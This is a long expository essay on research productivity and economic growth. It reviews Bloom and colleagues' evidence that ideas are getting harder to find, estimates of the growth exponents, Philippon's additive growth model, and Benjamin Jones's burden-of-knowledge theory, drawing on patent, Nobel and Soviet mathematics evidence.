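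The totals also don't show that research productivity in cancer rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell by more than it had risen. Between 1985 and 2006, the number of years of life saved per 100,000 people for each cancer trial fell from more than eight to just over one. For breast cancer, it fell from about 16 to less than one. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields ideas get easier to find before they get harder.

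Guzey and colleagues noticed that the death rates for the two diseases measure different things. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues used the chance that a diagnosed patient dies within five years. For heart disease, they used deaths among everyone aged 55 to 64, so preventing a heart attack counts as a success for research but preventing a tumour does not. According to a comment in Bloom and colleagues' code, they first tried the overall death rate for cancer, then switched to survival after diagnosis when they saw that the overall rate had risen until the early 1990s. Guzey and colleagues suspect that Bloom and colleagues chose whichever rate gave the nicer result.

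The paper states both choices openly, and the change for cancer is defensible. Measured by the overall death rate, cancer research would have had negative output for more than a decade, even though patients were surviving longer. The programmer's explanation was that fewer people were dying of other causes, so more lived long enough to get cancer. But survival after diagnosis is also a flawed measure, because it lengthens when doctors find tumours earlier, even if patients die on the same date as before. Wider screening might explain part of the rise and fall in measured productivity. Bloom and colleagues did not discuss death rates in their reply.

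Critics also object that the method gives researchers more credit when a disease becomes more common, since the share of deaths is one of the three numbers. But cancer's share of deaths was rising early in the period, so holding it fixed would lower the later output and make the fall in research productivity larger.

Guzey and colleagues also show that the result depends heavily on the unit used to count ideas. They calculate that medical research productivity between 1975 and 2006 fell 1.9-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage to life expectancy, but rose 1.2-fold if each extra year of life takes more ideas than the one before. They think the second assumption is more reasonable, because the risk of death climbs steeply with age. It may well be, but it still means that longer lives are getting harder to achieve, because each idea extends life by less, even if ideas are no harder to find.

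### Listed companies

Chips, crops and diseases might be unusual, so Bloom and colleagues repeated the exercise with Compustat, a database of companies listed on the American stock market. They began with the 15,128 companies that had reported research spending since 1980. They measured output by growth in sales, stock-market value, employment and sales per worker. In theory, sales and employment are the better measures, because a company with a good idea tends to hire more people and sell more until an extra worker brings in no more there than elsewhere. Its sales per worker may therefore hardly change.

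A company needed at least three yearly growth figures in a decade and records for two consecutive decades to enter the sample. Bloom and colleagues also dropped any decade in which a company's output measure shrank, reasoning that innovation doesn't make companies shrink. When output was measured by sales, these rules left 1,712 companies with two decades of records and 149 with four.

The average decline in research productivity ranged from 4.2% a year, measured by sales per worker over four decades, to 14.5% a year, measured by employment over three. Measured by sales, research productivity rose at 22% of the companies with two decades of records, 12% of those with three and 15% of those with four. It stayed roughly constant, changing by less than 1% a year, at fewer than 5% of companies.

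Dropping the shrinking companies makes little difference to the trend, even though a company that spends heavily on research and shrinks anyway has low research productivity. When Bloom and colleagues kept those companies and set any growth below 1% to exactly 1%, the three-decade sample grew from 469 companies to 986, and research productivity fell by 10.3% a year instead of 11.1%. When they also trimmed an equal number of the fastest-growing companies, it fell by 8.9% a year.

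A bigger problem, as in the German and Chinese studies, is that the sample follows companies as they age. In the two-decade sample, research effort doubled and sales growth roughly halved, accounting for the 3.9-fold fall in research productivity. About half of the fall therefore comes from slower growth, unlike the fall for chips, which came entirely from rising effort. Some of that slowdown may reflect the companies' aging.

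*The Rising Returns to R&D*, a 2025 working paper based on Census Bureau records of American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that the extra productivity from an additional dollar of research had risen sharply, that research becomes obsolete faster, and that technological rivalry between firms has grown. These rising returns and the Compustat decline could both be real. If competitors overtake each improvement sooner, a company may gain more from each project and still need more projects to keep growing at the same rate. The Compustat decline would then reflect faster obsolescence as well as ideas getting harder to find.

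### Choosing cases for their data

Guzey and colleagues argue more generally that Bloom and colleagues chose units in which output was steady, so that the number of researchers alone determined the result. This is true of the main chip estimate, where output is constant by assumption, but not of crops, where yield growth more than halved for corn and nearly tripled for cotton, or of cancer, where research productivity rose for a decade. The criticism still has some merit, because Bloom and colleagues explain in slides from 2018 that their results come from comparing a series without a trend with one that has a trend. When research effort rises 5-fold or 20-fold, almost any steady measure of output will show a fall in research productivity, and the exact size of that fall means little.

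According to the slides, Bloom and colleagues chose cases for which they had good measures of both output and research. They considered engines, the speed of air travel, the price of light, solar panels and gene sequencing, but dropped each because they could not measure the research behind it. One difficulty with gene sequencing was that much of the progress came from cheaper computing. Guzey and colleagues reply that chip makers use computers too, so the same reasoning should have excluded Moore's law.

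This selection could bias the results in either direction. Gene sequencing and solar power became cheaper very quickly, and including them might have made the decline in research productivity look smaller. But airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, so including air travel would probably have made the decline look larger. The choice of measure within each field is a clearer source of bias. Chip designers have shifted some of their effort from speed to saving energy, and drug researchers may work on patients' comfort as well as their survival. This research adds to measured effort but not to measured output.

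Relying on long records also favours old fields. A technology can have forty years of data on one consistent measure only if it has existed that long and remained worth improving in the same way. Guzey and colleagues point out that an economist working a century ago would have had to study gears or electromechanical relays, and could have learned nothing from them about transistors. Nicholas Bloom conceded much of this in an interview they quote, saying it seemed "pretty obvious that individual areas are going to slow down" and that the question was whether enough new fields were appearing to make up for the slowdown.

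So the cases are good evidence against the theory they were meant to test, but much weaker evidence about the average for the economy, because nobody knows how much research resembles work on corn or breast cancer. Research productivity in cancer rose for about a decade before it fell, and a sample of younger fields might contain many more such rises.

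## How fast the returns fall, and what that implies for growth

Research productivity fell 18-fold for computer chips and 41-fold for the American economy, but these figures don't show how quickly the returns to research diminish, because technology advanced by very different amounts. The number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while American TFP only roughly tripled after the 1930s. To compare the two, economists add two exponents to Romer's equation:

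growth of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent β measures how fast returns diminish. If β is 3, a 1% rise in technology lowers research productivity by about 3%, and a doubling lowers it to an eighth, since 2³ = 8. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers immediately doubles the rate at which they produce ideas. If λ is 0.5, doubling that rate takes four times as many researchers. Romer's equation is the special case in which β is 0 and λ is 1.

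If β is exactly 1, a team of constant size adds the same amount to A every year. If β is below 1, the team adds more each year, because earlier discoveries help more than they hinder, and if β is above 1, it adds less. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts β at about 3 for the American economy, so even gains of a fixed size are getting harder to achieve. For chips, β is only 0.2, which is why the number of transistors added per researcher could rise sharply while research productivity, measured by percentage growth, fell.

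### Steady growth with falling research productivity

Growth is steady when the right-hand side of the equation stays constant. Rising research effort pushes it up each year by λ times the growth of S, and advancing technology pulls it down by β times the growth of A. When the two cancel,

growth of A = λ × growth of S ÷ β

Research productivity can therefore fall for ever without growth slowing, provided that research effort keeps growing fast enough.

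Bloom and colleagues set λ at one and estimated β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of technology. In the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while TFP grew by about 1.5%, so β is a little above 3. They estimated β at 3.4 in the 2017 version and 3.1 in the published one. With β at 3.1, research effort growing by 4.3% a year supports TFP growth of about 1.4%. In chips, research productivity fell by 7% a year while the transistor count grew by 35%, so β is 7 ÷ 35 = 0.2, and research effort growing by 7% a year supports 35% annual growth in the transistor count.

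| Case | β | Research needed to keep growth constant once A has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |
| Listed companies, by sales | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| Whole economy | 3.1 | 8.6 times |
| Wheat, broad count | 3.7 | 13 times |
| Soybeans, broad count | 3.8 | 14 times |
| Corn, broad count | 4.5 | 23 times |

Chips have the lowest β in the table, even though research productivity fell faster there than in the economy as a whole. The fall was steep because chip makers expanded their research so quickly. The same equation implies that if they had kept research effort at its 1971 level, research productivity would have fallen only 4-fold by 2014, and the transistor count would have risen about a thousandfold instead of three-million-fold.

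Bloom and colleagues suggest that the chip industry kept spending because so many other industries wanted better chips. By their own narrow counts, research on corn and soybean seeds grew faster than research on chips, although they write that chip research grew faster than research anywhere else in the economy.

### A richer country, but not a faster-growing one

Suppose a country's technology is growing by 1% a year, and its government permanently doubles the share of workers in research. If λ is 1, growth jumps to 2%, and in Romer's model it would stay there. But if β is 3, the faster advance makes further advances harder, and Jones calculates that half of the extra growth disappears within 14 years. Growth eventually returns to 1%, but the country stays richer because its technology remains about 26% more advanced than it would otherwise have been (2 to the power of one-third).

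How long the boost lasts depends heavily on β. In the same example, half of the extra growth would disappear in 41 years if β were 1, and in 203 years if the whole economy had the same β as chips. With a decline that slow, the difference from Romer's model would hardly matter to anyone alive today.

Since the share of workers in research can't rise forever, research effort can grow indefinitely only if the population does. Jones takes λ/β to be about one-third, so population growth of 1% a year supports growth in income per person of about 0.3% a year. The relevant population is that of all the countries that share ideas, so Luxembourg can grow by using ideas from other countries, and Japan's shrinking population doesn't by itself determine its growth rate.

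Better education can't take the place of more people indefinitely. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive, twenty years makes them much more productive, but the next generation, with the same twenty years, will be no more productive than they were. For education alone to sustain growth, a student whose parents knew twice as much would have to learn twice as much in every hour of school, and Jones sees essentially no evidence that this happens.

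### How much past growth was temporary

If population growth of 1% supports income growth of only 0.3%, the 2% growth in American incomes since the 1950s needs explaining. Jones divides that 2% roughly as follows.

| Source | Percentage points of growth a year |
|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of workers and capital | 0.3 |
| More of the workforce in research | 0.7 |
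| Population growth | 0.3 |

The schooling figure comes from a rise of slightly under one year per decade in the twentieth century, with each year adding at least 5% to a worker's output. The share of the population in work rose from about 55% to 62%, mainly because more women took jobs. The figure for better use of workers comes from a study of falling discrimination against women and Black Americans. It is the least certain of the three, because another study found that manufacturers had become worse at putting workers and capital where they were most productive.

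That leaves one point of growth from new ideas. Jones attributed 0.33 points of it to population growth by assuming that λ/β was one-third and that the labour force grew by 1% a year, and he credited the rest to the rising research share. If λ/β were a quarter, population growth would contribute only 0.25 points, which would make the outlook for growth slightly worse.

On these figures, more than 80% of growth came from sources that can't continue forever. The shares of Americans finishing high school and college have already been roughly flat since the 1990s. Once every temporary source has run out, growth falls to about 0.3% a year. The accounting doesn't show when that will happen, and Jones acknowledges that some of the trends could last another 50 or 100 years.

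Growth in the number of researchers may already be slowing. Between 1981–2003 and 2003–2018, it fell from 3.4% to 2.1% a year in the United States and from 4.1% to 2.8% in the OECD countries. If those slower rates were permanent, long-run economic growth would fall by about a third. Adding China and Russia to the OECD total removes most of the slowdown, though nobody knows how much of China's research went into catching up with existing technology rather than adding to it.

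The world could still recruit many more researchers. It has fewer than 10 million working full-time, or one or two for every thousand people. Jones calculates that if the number rose threefold or sevenfold as China, India and other countries develop, incomes would eventually be 1.4 or 1.9 times as high. If half of that gain arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to yearly growth. Women made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016, and removing the barriers they face might raise growth by up to 0.3 points a year over a century. Machines that could do research would also raise S.

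### Constant and shrinking populations

If research effort stopped growing, growth would slow, but technology would keep advancing. In the table below, A starts at 100 and initially grows at 1% a year, and research effort stays constant for a century.

| β | A after 100 years | Growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Romer) | 272 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 249 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 159 | 0.25% |

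Even with β at 3, A has no ceiling. It would double in a little over two centuries, and the next doubling would take about nineteen centuries.

A shrinking number of researchers has a much worse effect. If the number falls by 1% a year for ever, all future research adds up to only a hundred years' work at today's level. With λ at 1, A would approach a limit of 159 if β is 3, or 272 if β is 0, as in Romer's model. So this kind of stagnation doesn't depend on ideas getting harder to find, although diminishing returns lower the limit.

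Jones calls this the "empty planet" outcome, in which living standards stop rising while the population dwindles away. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to hold steady without immigration. Between 2015 and 2020 the figure was 1.3 in Italy and Spain, 1.7 in China and 1.8 in the United States, although the world average was still 2.5. Because so few people now work in research, a rising share of researchers could make up for a falling population for a long time, but not forever.

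### How well economists know β and λ

These forecasts depend on exponents that nobody has measured directly. Bloom and colleagues assumed that the equation holds, chose a value for λ and worked out the β that fits. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.75 reduces β for the whole economy from 3.1 to about 2.5, but hardly changes the ratio λ/β, which determines long-run growth.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to estimate both exponents from the same American data, using yearly figures from 1948 to 2014. TFP and research effort both rose steadily over the period, with a correlation of 0.974, so a high λ combined with a high β fits the data about as well as a low λ with a low β. They calculated that the 67 yearly observations provide only about as much information for telling the exponents apart as three would.

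Their best estimates were 5.4 for β and 1.3 for λ, but the margins of error were so wide that a β of 1 or 10 would also fit the data. The ratio λ/β was much better determined, at about 0.25, provided that λ is above zero. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a ratio of 0.32. With population growth of 1% a year, the two ratios imply similar long-run growth rates of 0.25% and 0.32% a year. The uncertainty about β still matters for policy. In Jones's example of doubled research, half of the extra growth disappears after 41 years if β is 1 and after 8 years if β is 5.

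Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean research effort had no effect on TFP. If it had none, a fit as good as theirs would occur by chance about 13% of the time. They conclude that the data give only weak evidence that research, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, influenced TFP, and that a reader who doubts the link could reasonably reject the whole finding.

This shows that little can be learned about cause and effect from two smooth trends, but it isn't evidence that research is useless. Their best estimate of λ is above one, and studies of individual firms and industries have found that research raises productivity. The claim that more researchers drove American growth has to rest on studies like these, because the national totals can't establish it.

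The simplest way to estimate λ/β is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort, but this works only when growth has settled into a steady state. Erdil and colleagues tested this shortcut on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured efficiency by how much less computing newer versions needed to play equally well, and research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, a ratio of 2.4, but fitting the full equation gave 0.8. For the American economy, the shortcut gives 0.27, close to their estimate from the full equation, so this error probably doesn't affect the national figures much.

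Measuring research badly is a bigger risk than choosing a poor formula. For corn, β is 4.5 if the research includes crop protection and 7.2 if it covers only seeds. For cotton, the same choice changes the sign of β, from −0.9 to 2.5. The measure of technology matters too. If 0.3 of the 1.3 points of yearly TFP growth in Jones's accounting came from better use of workers and capital, ideas contributed only one point, and λ/β is about a quarter lower than an estimate based on total TFP growth.

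Alston and Pardey emphasized the delays between research and its benefits. These delays don't affect λ/β while everything grows steadily, but when the growth of research changes, TFP responds late. With a twenty-year delay, the slower growth in the number of researchers since 2003 would only now be starting to affect productivity, and estimates that match each year's TFP growth with the same year's research would miss the delayed effect.

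### Growth in a straight line

Philippon avoids the problem of measuring research by looking only at TFP. He tested his additive model, in which TFP rises by a fixed amount each year, against exponential growth, using data for the postwar United States and for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019. He forecast TFP ten years ahead from the data available at the time. The additive forecasts were more accurate in all 23 countries, and the errors of the exponential forecasts were 30% to 60% larger on average.

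Philippon calculated in 2022 that if the American population stayed constant, output in 2060 would be 59% higher than in 2020 under additive growth and about twice as high under exponential growth. Under additive growth, TFP rises by a constant amount each year, but income per person rises by a larger amount each year because better technology leads firms to invest in more equipment. The growth rate of income per person still drifts towards zero.

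In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compared the models more formally. They began by giving the additive model a 10% chance of being the better one, then updated that probability with each new year of data. American data up to 1960 hardly changed the probability, but by 2022 it was close to 100%. Long-range predictions by professional forecasters also matched the additive model better. TFP in Taiwan and South Korea rose in nearly straight lines even during their economic miracles. The evidence for China was ambiguous, and Ireland was a clear exception.

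But the American line bends sharply. If TFP in 1890 is set at 1, the yearly gain was about 0.02 until the 1930s and about 0.07 by 1950. Using British income per person for earlier centuries, Philippon found two more bends, one between 1650 and 1700 and another around 1830. He links such bends to major technologies like electricity. Over several centuries, a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, looks much more like exponential growth. The additive model is therefore useful for forecasting between bends, but it can't predict when the next one will come.

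A comment in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, an online forum thread, summarizes a critique of the additive (straight-line) model. According to the critique, exponential growth fits better over long periods, and the additive model fits recent data better mainly because of what each model assumes about random shocks. The second point has some merit, because American TFP growth rates varied about three times as much before the Second World War as after it, which counts against a model whose shocks are always the same percentage of TFP. But the additive model also does better when Callum Jones and colleagues compare only the central forecasts and ignore the predicted range of error, so the assumptions about shocks can't be the whole explanation.

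The comparison also leaves out everything between the two models. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reject a TFP path that curves upwards more gently than exponential growth. In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, they make the more careful claim that American growth is "conditionally additive", meaning that the expected size of the next gain doesn't rise in proportion to the current level of TFP.

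Philippon's best argument against exponential growth is a thought experiment. If the American boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier, GDP today would be about twice as high under exponential growth, because the head start would have compounded. Under additive growth it would be about 15% higher, which he finds far more believable. This is a good reason to doubt Romer's equation, but not the semi-endogenous model, in which an early discovery makes later ones harder and the head start shrinks.

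The general equation produces additive growth if β is 1 and research effort is constant, and Callum Jones and colleagues infer that β is close to 1 for the economy. But measured research effort rose about 30-fold between 1948 and 2014, while TFP rose about 2.5-fold. For a 30-fold increase in research to produce only additive growth, β would have to be about 4.6 with λ at 1, which is higher than Bloom and colleagues' estimate. Additive growth therefore implies a low β only if the true amount of research hardly grew. Callum Jones and colleagues correctly point out that formal research spending covers only a fraction of innovative work, but the rest of that work would have had to shrink a great deal to offset a 30-fold rise.

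Philippon acknowledges that a growing number of researchers would normally bend the line upwards. He suggests that the extra researchers might spread out over more products, as in Young's model, or that returns to research might diminish very steeply, which would mean that ideas are getting harder to find.

Growth rates decline both under a law of additive growth and in a semi-endogenous economy whose temporary sources of growth are running out, so TFP figures alone can't distinguish the two. They would differ if research effort stopped growing. An economy that was then adding one point a year to its technology would still be adding one point a year a century later if β were 1, but only 0.4 if β were 3.

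## The burden of knowledge

The exponent β measures how quickly the returns to research diminish, but it doesn't explain why they do. One explanation starts with the people who do the research. Nobody is born knowing any chemistry, so each generation has to learn what earlier ones discovered before it can add anything, and the more they discovered, the longer that takes. Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, a paper that appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2009, called this the burden of knowledge. (He is a different economist from Charles Jones, who developed the semi-endogenous theory of growth.)

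Isaac Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants, and Romer's model likewise assumes that new ideas build on earlier ones. Benjamin Jones adds that anyone standing on giants' shoulders "must first climb up their backs". By this he means that researchers must first learn what is already known, which takes longer as knowledge accumulates.

### Longer study or narrower expertise

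Children can inherit a factory from their parents, but they have to learn for themselves what their parents knew. When there is more to learn before they can do research, people can study for more years, which leaves fewer for research, or learn a smaller part of their field. Software can be copied along with everything it has learned, so machines might avoid part of this burden.

Suppose a field has ten subjects and each takes a year to learn. A student who begins at 20 can master all ten by 30. If each subject later takes a year and a half, a new student who wants to master the whole field will be 35 before she starts work. She could still start at 30 if she learned only six or seven subjects, but then she would need colleagues for any project that involved the others. Either way, she will probably discover less in her lifetime than her predecessor did.

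The invention of the microprocessor shows why narrow expertise leads to teamwork. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. According to a history that Benjamin Jones quotes, the engineer Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

### The innovator's choice

In Benjamin Jones's model, each person chooses at the start of life between ordinary work and research. Those who choose research also choose a field and how much of it to learn. The cost of their education depends on the breadth of their expertise, b, and on the depth of the field, D, which is the amount there is to know about each subject:

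cost of education = (b × D)^ε

Depth grows with technology, so that a 1% rise in A raises D by δ percent. Broad expertise is worth paying for because a researcher who knows more facts and methods can combine them in more ways. A 1% increase in breadth raises her flow of ideas by θ percent. (The letter θ is a substitute for the paper's own symbol.)

Under these equations, researchers do best by spending the same fraction of their lifetime income on education. Incomes rise with technology, so each generation buys more education than the last. Expertise narrows only if depth grows faster than education, which happens when δ > 1/ε.

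For example, suppose ε is 2, so that learning twice as much costs four times as much, and δ is 1. When technology doubles, incomes double and researchers spend twice as much on education, which pays for 1.41 times as much learning. But the amount to know about each subject also doubles, so researchers' breadth falls by 29%. If δ were 0.5, the amount to know about each subject would rise only 1.41-fold, and breadth would stay the same. So the frontier can advance without researchers becoming more specialized.

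The model also shows where the burden enters the idea production function. In the notation used for the whole economy,

β = (1 − φ) + θ × (δ − 1/ε)

where φ measures how much existing technology helps a researcher whose breadth doesn't change. In Romer's model φ is 1 and there is no burden, so β is 0. The second term is the burden. It makes research productivity fall even if Romer was right about how much old ideas help with new ones. In the example above, with θ at 1, the burden adds 0.5 to β. As in other semi-endogenous models, the economy can then keep growing at a steady rate only if its population grows.

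Benjamin Jones did not estimate these parameters, so the size of the second term is unknown. In the example, the burden alone would produce the whole economy's β of 3.1 only if a field's depth more than quadrupled whenever technology doubled. That seems like a lot, although a steeper cost of learning would make the requirement easier to meet. (The model requires θ to be smaller than ε, because otherwise researchers would want unlimited education.)

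The model also implies that researchers at the same date get the same amount of education in every field, even if some fields require more learning. Drug research may require much more than toy design, but that discourages people from entering it, so those who do enter face fewer rivals. People enter whichever field pays more until lifetime incomes in the two are equal, and since researchers spend a fixed share of income on education, their education is equal too. Drug researchers cope with the greater depth entirely by specializing more and working in larger teams.

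Researchers in this model finish learning before they start discovering, but in reality they also have to keep up with one another. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models a community in which researchers who have fallen behind must catch up before they can add anything. When a researcher has more colleagues, someone else moves ahead more often, and she spends more of her time catching up. The speed of progress rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5. But this second model assumes that everyone has to follow everything, and specialization helps researchers avoid that.

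### Six patterns in patents

Benjamin Jones looked for signs of the burden in 2.1 million patents that the United States granted between 1975 and 1999. He reported how three characteristics of inventors changed over time and differed between deep and shallow areas of knowledge.

| | Over time | Where knowledge is deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first patent | Rose 0.66 years a decade | About the same |
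| Chance of switching fields | Fell 6% a decade | Lower |
| Inventors per patent | Rose from 1.73 to 2.33 | Higher |

The rise in team size is the most solid result. Teams grew by 35% over the period, with increases in all 36 technological categories he examined.

To measure specialization, he calculated how often an inventor's next patent was in a different class, out of 414. He counted only people who patented alone, because a specialist with the right colleagues can appear on patents in many fields. About 54% switched classes, and the share fell by roughly a third of a percentage point each year. It declined in 34 of the 36 categories.

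The evidence on age is weaker. Patents don't give birth dates, so he used a program to look up inventors by name and zip code on a public website, and found about 56,000. Zip codes were available only for inventors who had not signed over their rights to an employer when the patent was granted, so the sample leans towards independent inventors and covers only 7.5% of US inventors. He then studied people whose first recorded patent came after 1985, when they were between 25 and 35. Some of the rise in the average age at first patent may reflect the baby boom, since the largest birth cohorts moved from the lower half of that age range to the upper end during those years. His regressions control for technology, ownership and team size, but not for cohort size.

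Benjamin Jones measured the depth of knowledge behind each patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on back to 1975. Patents one standard deviation deeper than average had about 0.15 more inventors, and those three standard deviations deeper had about 0.8 more. Teams averaged 2.9 inventors for drugs and 1.4 for amusement devices. But in 31 of the 36 patent categories, including X-rays and furniture, inventors obtained their first patent at an average age of 29.

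The model implies this uniformity, but the method exaggerates it. The comparison includes only people aged 23 to 33, which leaves out anyone who took until 38 to reach the frontier and limits how much the averages can differ. The six patterns are also a weak test of the model. A 2005 working paper version of *The Burden of Knowledge* presented them as tests of its predictions, but the later version presented them first and then built a model to explain them.

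Inventors are starting later and staying closer to one specialty, and the two trends together make the best argument for the burden of knowledge. If people were studying longer for an unrelated reason, such as rising incomes, they should finish knowing more of their field. If training takes 10% longer and covers 10% fewer subjects, each subject must take about 22% longer to learn. Benjamin Jones concludes that it is hard to explain both trends unless the frontier of knowledge has become more distant. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that people specialize because they have to, and not because specialists are better paid or find it easier to publish.

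### Nobel laureates and great inventors

The patent records cover only 25 years. For a longer view, Benjamin Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, collected the ages at which 544 Nobel laureates did their prizewinning work and at which 286 inventors produced advances listed in histories of technology. The average was about 39 in both groups. Only 7% had made their contribution by 26, the age at which Einstein and Paul Dirac made major ones.

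The average age rose by five or six years over the twentieth century, or by about eight after he allowed for changes in the mix of fields and countries. Some increase was inevitable because the population was ageing, so there were more 50-year-olds to make discoveries. To separate this effect from changes in careers, he compared the ages of 294 American-born laureates and inventors with census figures for the whole population, workers, and scientists and engineers. The ageing population explained about three of the eight years. The other five came from changes in the ages at which people were productive.

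Those changes all came at the start of the career. He estimated that the typical great innovator became active in research at about 23 in 1900 and 31 in 2000, while output later in life hardly changed. The age of peak output rose from about 30 to nearly 40. The eight-year delay is uncertain, with a margin of error from about three to fourteen years, and the estimate falls to about five years when innovators born in other countries are included. Still, a delay of that size is close to the trend for ordinary inventors, whose age at first patent was rising at a rate of six or seven years a century.

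Longer education accounts for part of the delay. Laureates finished their highest degree about four years later at the end of the century than at the beginning. The two world wars offer a rough test of whether delaying training also delays discovery. Laureates who were between their first and final degrees when a war began finished about two years later than others. Those whose training coincided with the start of the Second World War also made their great discoveries two or three years later. The First World War had little effect on when discoveries were made, though only ten laureates were between degrees when it began.

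The wars delayed discoveries by delaying training, but this does not show that researchers needed what the training taught them. If universities hire only people with doctorates, a war that postpones a student's doctorate will also postpone their research, even if they learn little while earning it.

### When Soviet mathematics reached the West

Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Uzzi found in 2007 that research teams had grown over the second half of the twentieth century in 170 of 171 fields of science and engineering and in all 54 fields of social science. Even in mathematics, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%. But Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis point out in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (2013) that teams could have grown for many reasons. Travel and communication became cheaper, and equipment such as particle accelerators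 became too expensive for one person. Laboratories began to credit people as authors when they would once have thanked them in a footnote. Academics under pressure to publish may also have spread their risks over more joint projects.

Isolating the effect of knowledge requires a case in which the frontier suddenly moved in some fields and not in others. The collapse of the Soviet Union provided one. Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, but their government restricted travel and foreign publication, and few Western researchers read Russian. After 1990 their work became widely available. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* that a problem had stumped him for 20 years, and that he had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Then, he said, a Soviet colleague told him that people in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on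 such problems.

Agrawal and colleagues compared the three subfields of theoretical mathematics in which Soviet researchers had published most relative to Americans with the three in which they had published least. The subfields with the most Soviet publishing included Fourier analysis and partial differential equations, and those with the least included commutative algebra. They left out every paper with a Soviet author so that the results would not simply reflect new collaborations with Soviet mathematicians.

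| Authors per paper | Before 1990 | After 1990 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three subfields with most Soviet work | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Three subfields with least Soviet work | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

After adjusting for differences between years and subfields, they found that teams had grown by an extra 8% in the subfields where Soviet work was strongest. The gap in team size between these subfields and the others had been stable for two decades before 1990 and widened gradually afterwards. Western papers in the Soviet-dominated subfields also began to cite more Soviet research, and their authors published in about 7% fewer areas of mathematics, relative to authors in other subfields.

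Soviet mathematicians also moved west, and the added competition for jobs could have caused some of the growth in teams. The researchers therefore repeated the test on Japanese journals, because few Soviet mathematicians had moved to Japan, and found an extra increase in team size of about 7%. The published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), adds that the effect outside the United States was unrelated to how many Soviet scholars lived in a country.

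This is the best evidence that more knowledge leads to larger teams, but the effect depends on how the subfields are grouped. It fell to about 5% when the top three subfields were compared with all the others. When all 33 were ranked by the amount of Soviet work, the effect was still statistically significant in the Japanese journals but not in the main analysis.

The 7% figure for specialization compares everyone who published before 1990 with everyone who published after. When Agrawal and colleagues followed the same individuals over time, breadth declined by only about 1%, so most of the change came from different people entering or leaving. That fits the burden of knowledge, since people choose their breadth mainly while they train, and early-career mathematicians did become about 6% narrower. But *Cognitive Mobility* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) found that many American mathematicians changed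 their research topics in response to the Soviet influx, so some of the broader ones may have moved elsewhere.

The study also didn't test whether mathematicians made fewer discoveries, which is what matters for growth. Borjas and Doran (2012), in a separate paper on the same events, found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped with Soviet work became less productive. They also found no evidence that total American output in mathematics grew much. Having to learn so much new material could have contributed to these results, but so could losing jobs and journal space to strong competitors.

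Agrawal and colleagues calculate that the extra 8% is about a quarter of the 33% growth in team size in the Soviet-dominated subfields. They do not treat this as a minimum for the effect of knowledge on teams, because researchers might absorb new work more easily when it arrives steadily than when it arrives suddenly, and in fields such as physics the cost of equipment probably matters more.

### Theories that make old knowledge unnecessary

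One objection is that new knowledge often replaces old knowledge. Astronomers once had to master Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles to predict the positions of the planets. Students who learned Kepler's ellipses could predict them more accurately without it. If discoveries regularly simplify fields in this way, the frontier could advance without beginners having to learn more to reach it.

Benjamin Jones's 2005 model doesn't require δ to be positive, so depth can fall as technology advances if new ideas simplify or replace old ones. He found an example in early twentieth-century physics, when Nobel laureates got younger, both when they finished their doctorates and when they did their great work. Their ages reached a minimum in the late 1920s, just as physicists completed quantum mechanics, and have risen since. The failure of classical physics had left a small set of puzzles that young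 people could reach quickly, because much of what their elders knew didn't help.

*Age and Great Invention* finds no similar fall in chemistry, medicine or economics, and concludes that such revolutions are rare. This seems right for the fields with Nobel Prizes, but a study of established fields will miss compression that comes from starting a new field. The first programmers, for example, had little earlier programming to learn.

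Even a scientific revolution may leave much of the old knowledge in place. Physics students still learn Newton's mechanics before relativity because it works well for most purposes. The figures for age and specialization also already reflect any compression of knowledge by better theories and textbooks. If that compression had kept up with discovery, researchers would not have needed to start later and specialize more, unless something else caused them to.

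A biologist can use an electron microscope without knowing how to build one, so researchers benefit from a good deal of knowledge they never have to learn. Benjamin Jones's model leaves this out, because it assumes that the members of a team must together know everything that underlies their field. It therefore exaggerates how much people have to learn as technology advances, although cheap and powerful tools have not stopped the average team from growing.

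### Credentials, funding and queues for jobs

The way universities and funding agencies work, rather than a more distant frontier of knowledge, might explain why scientists train for longer and specialize more. If there are more qualified people than posts, young scientists will spend longer as students and assistants whether or not they have more to learn. Competition for posts may also lead them to specialize, because concentrating on one topic is a quick way to build a publication record.

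Benjamin Jones considers whether longer training mainly helps scientists build the reputation they need to win grants. He replies that economics laureates have also got older, even though economists seldom need large grants. This addresses the cost of research, but economists still compete for posts and journal space, so they may need a reputation too. Longer lives are a less convincing explanation, because a ten-year-old American in 1900 could already expect to live past 60, and great discoveries after that age are uncommon.

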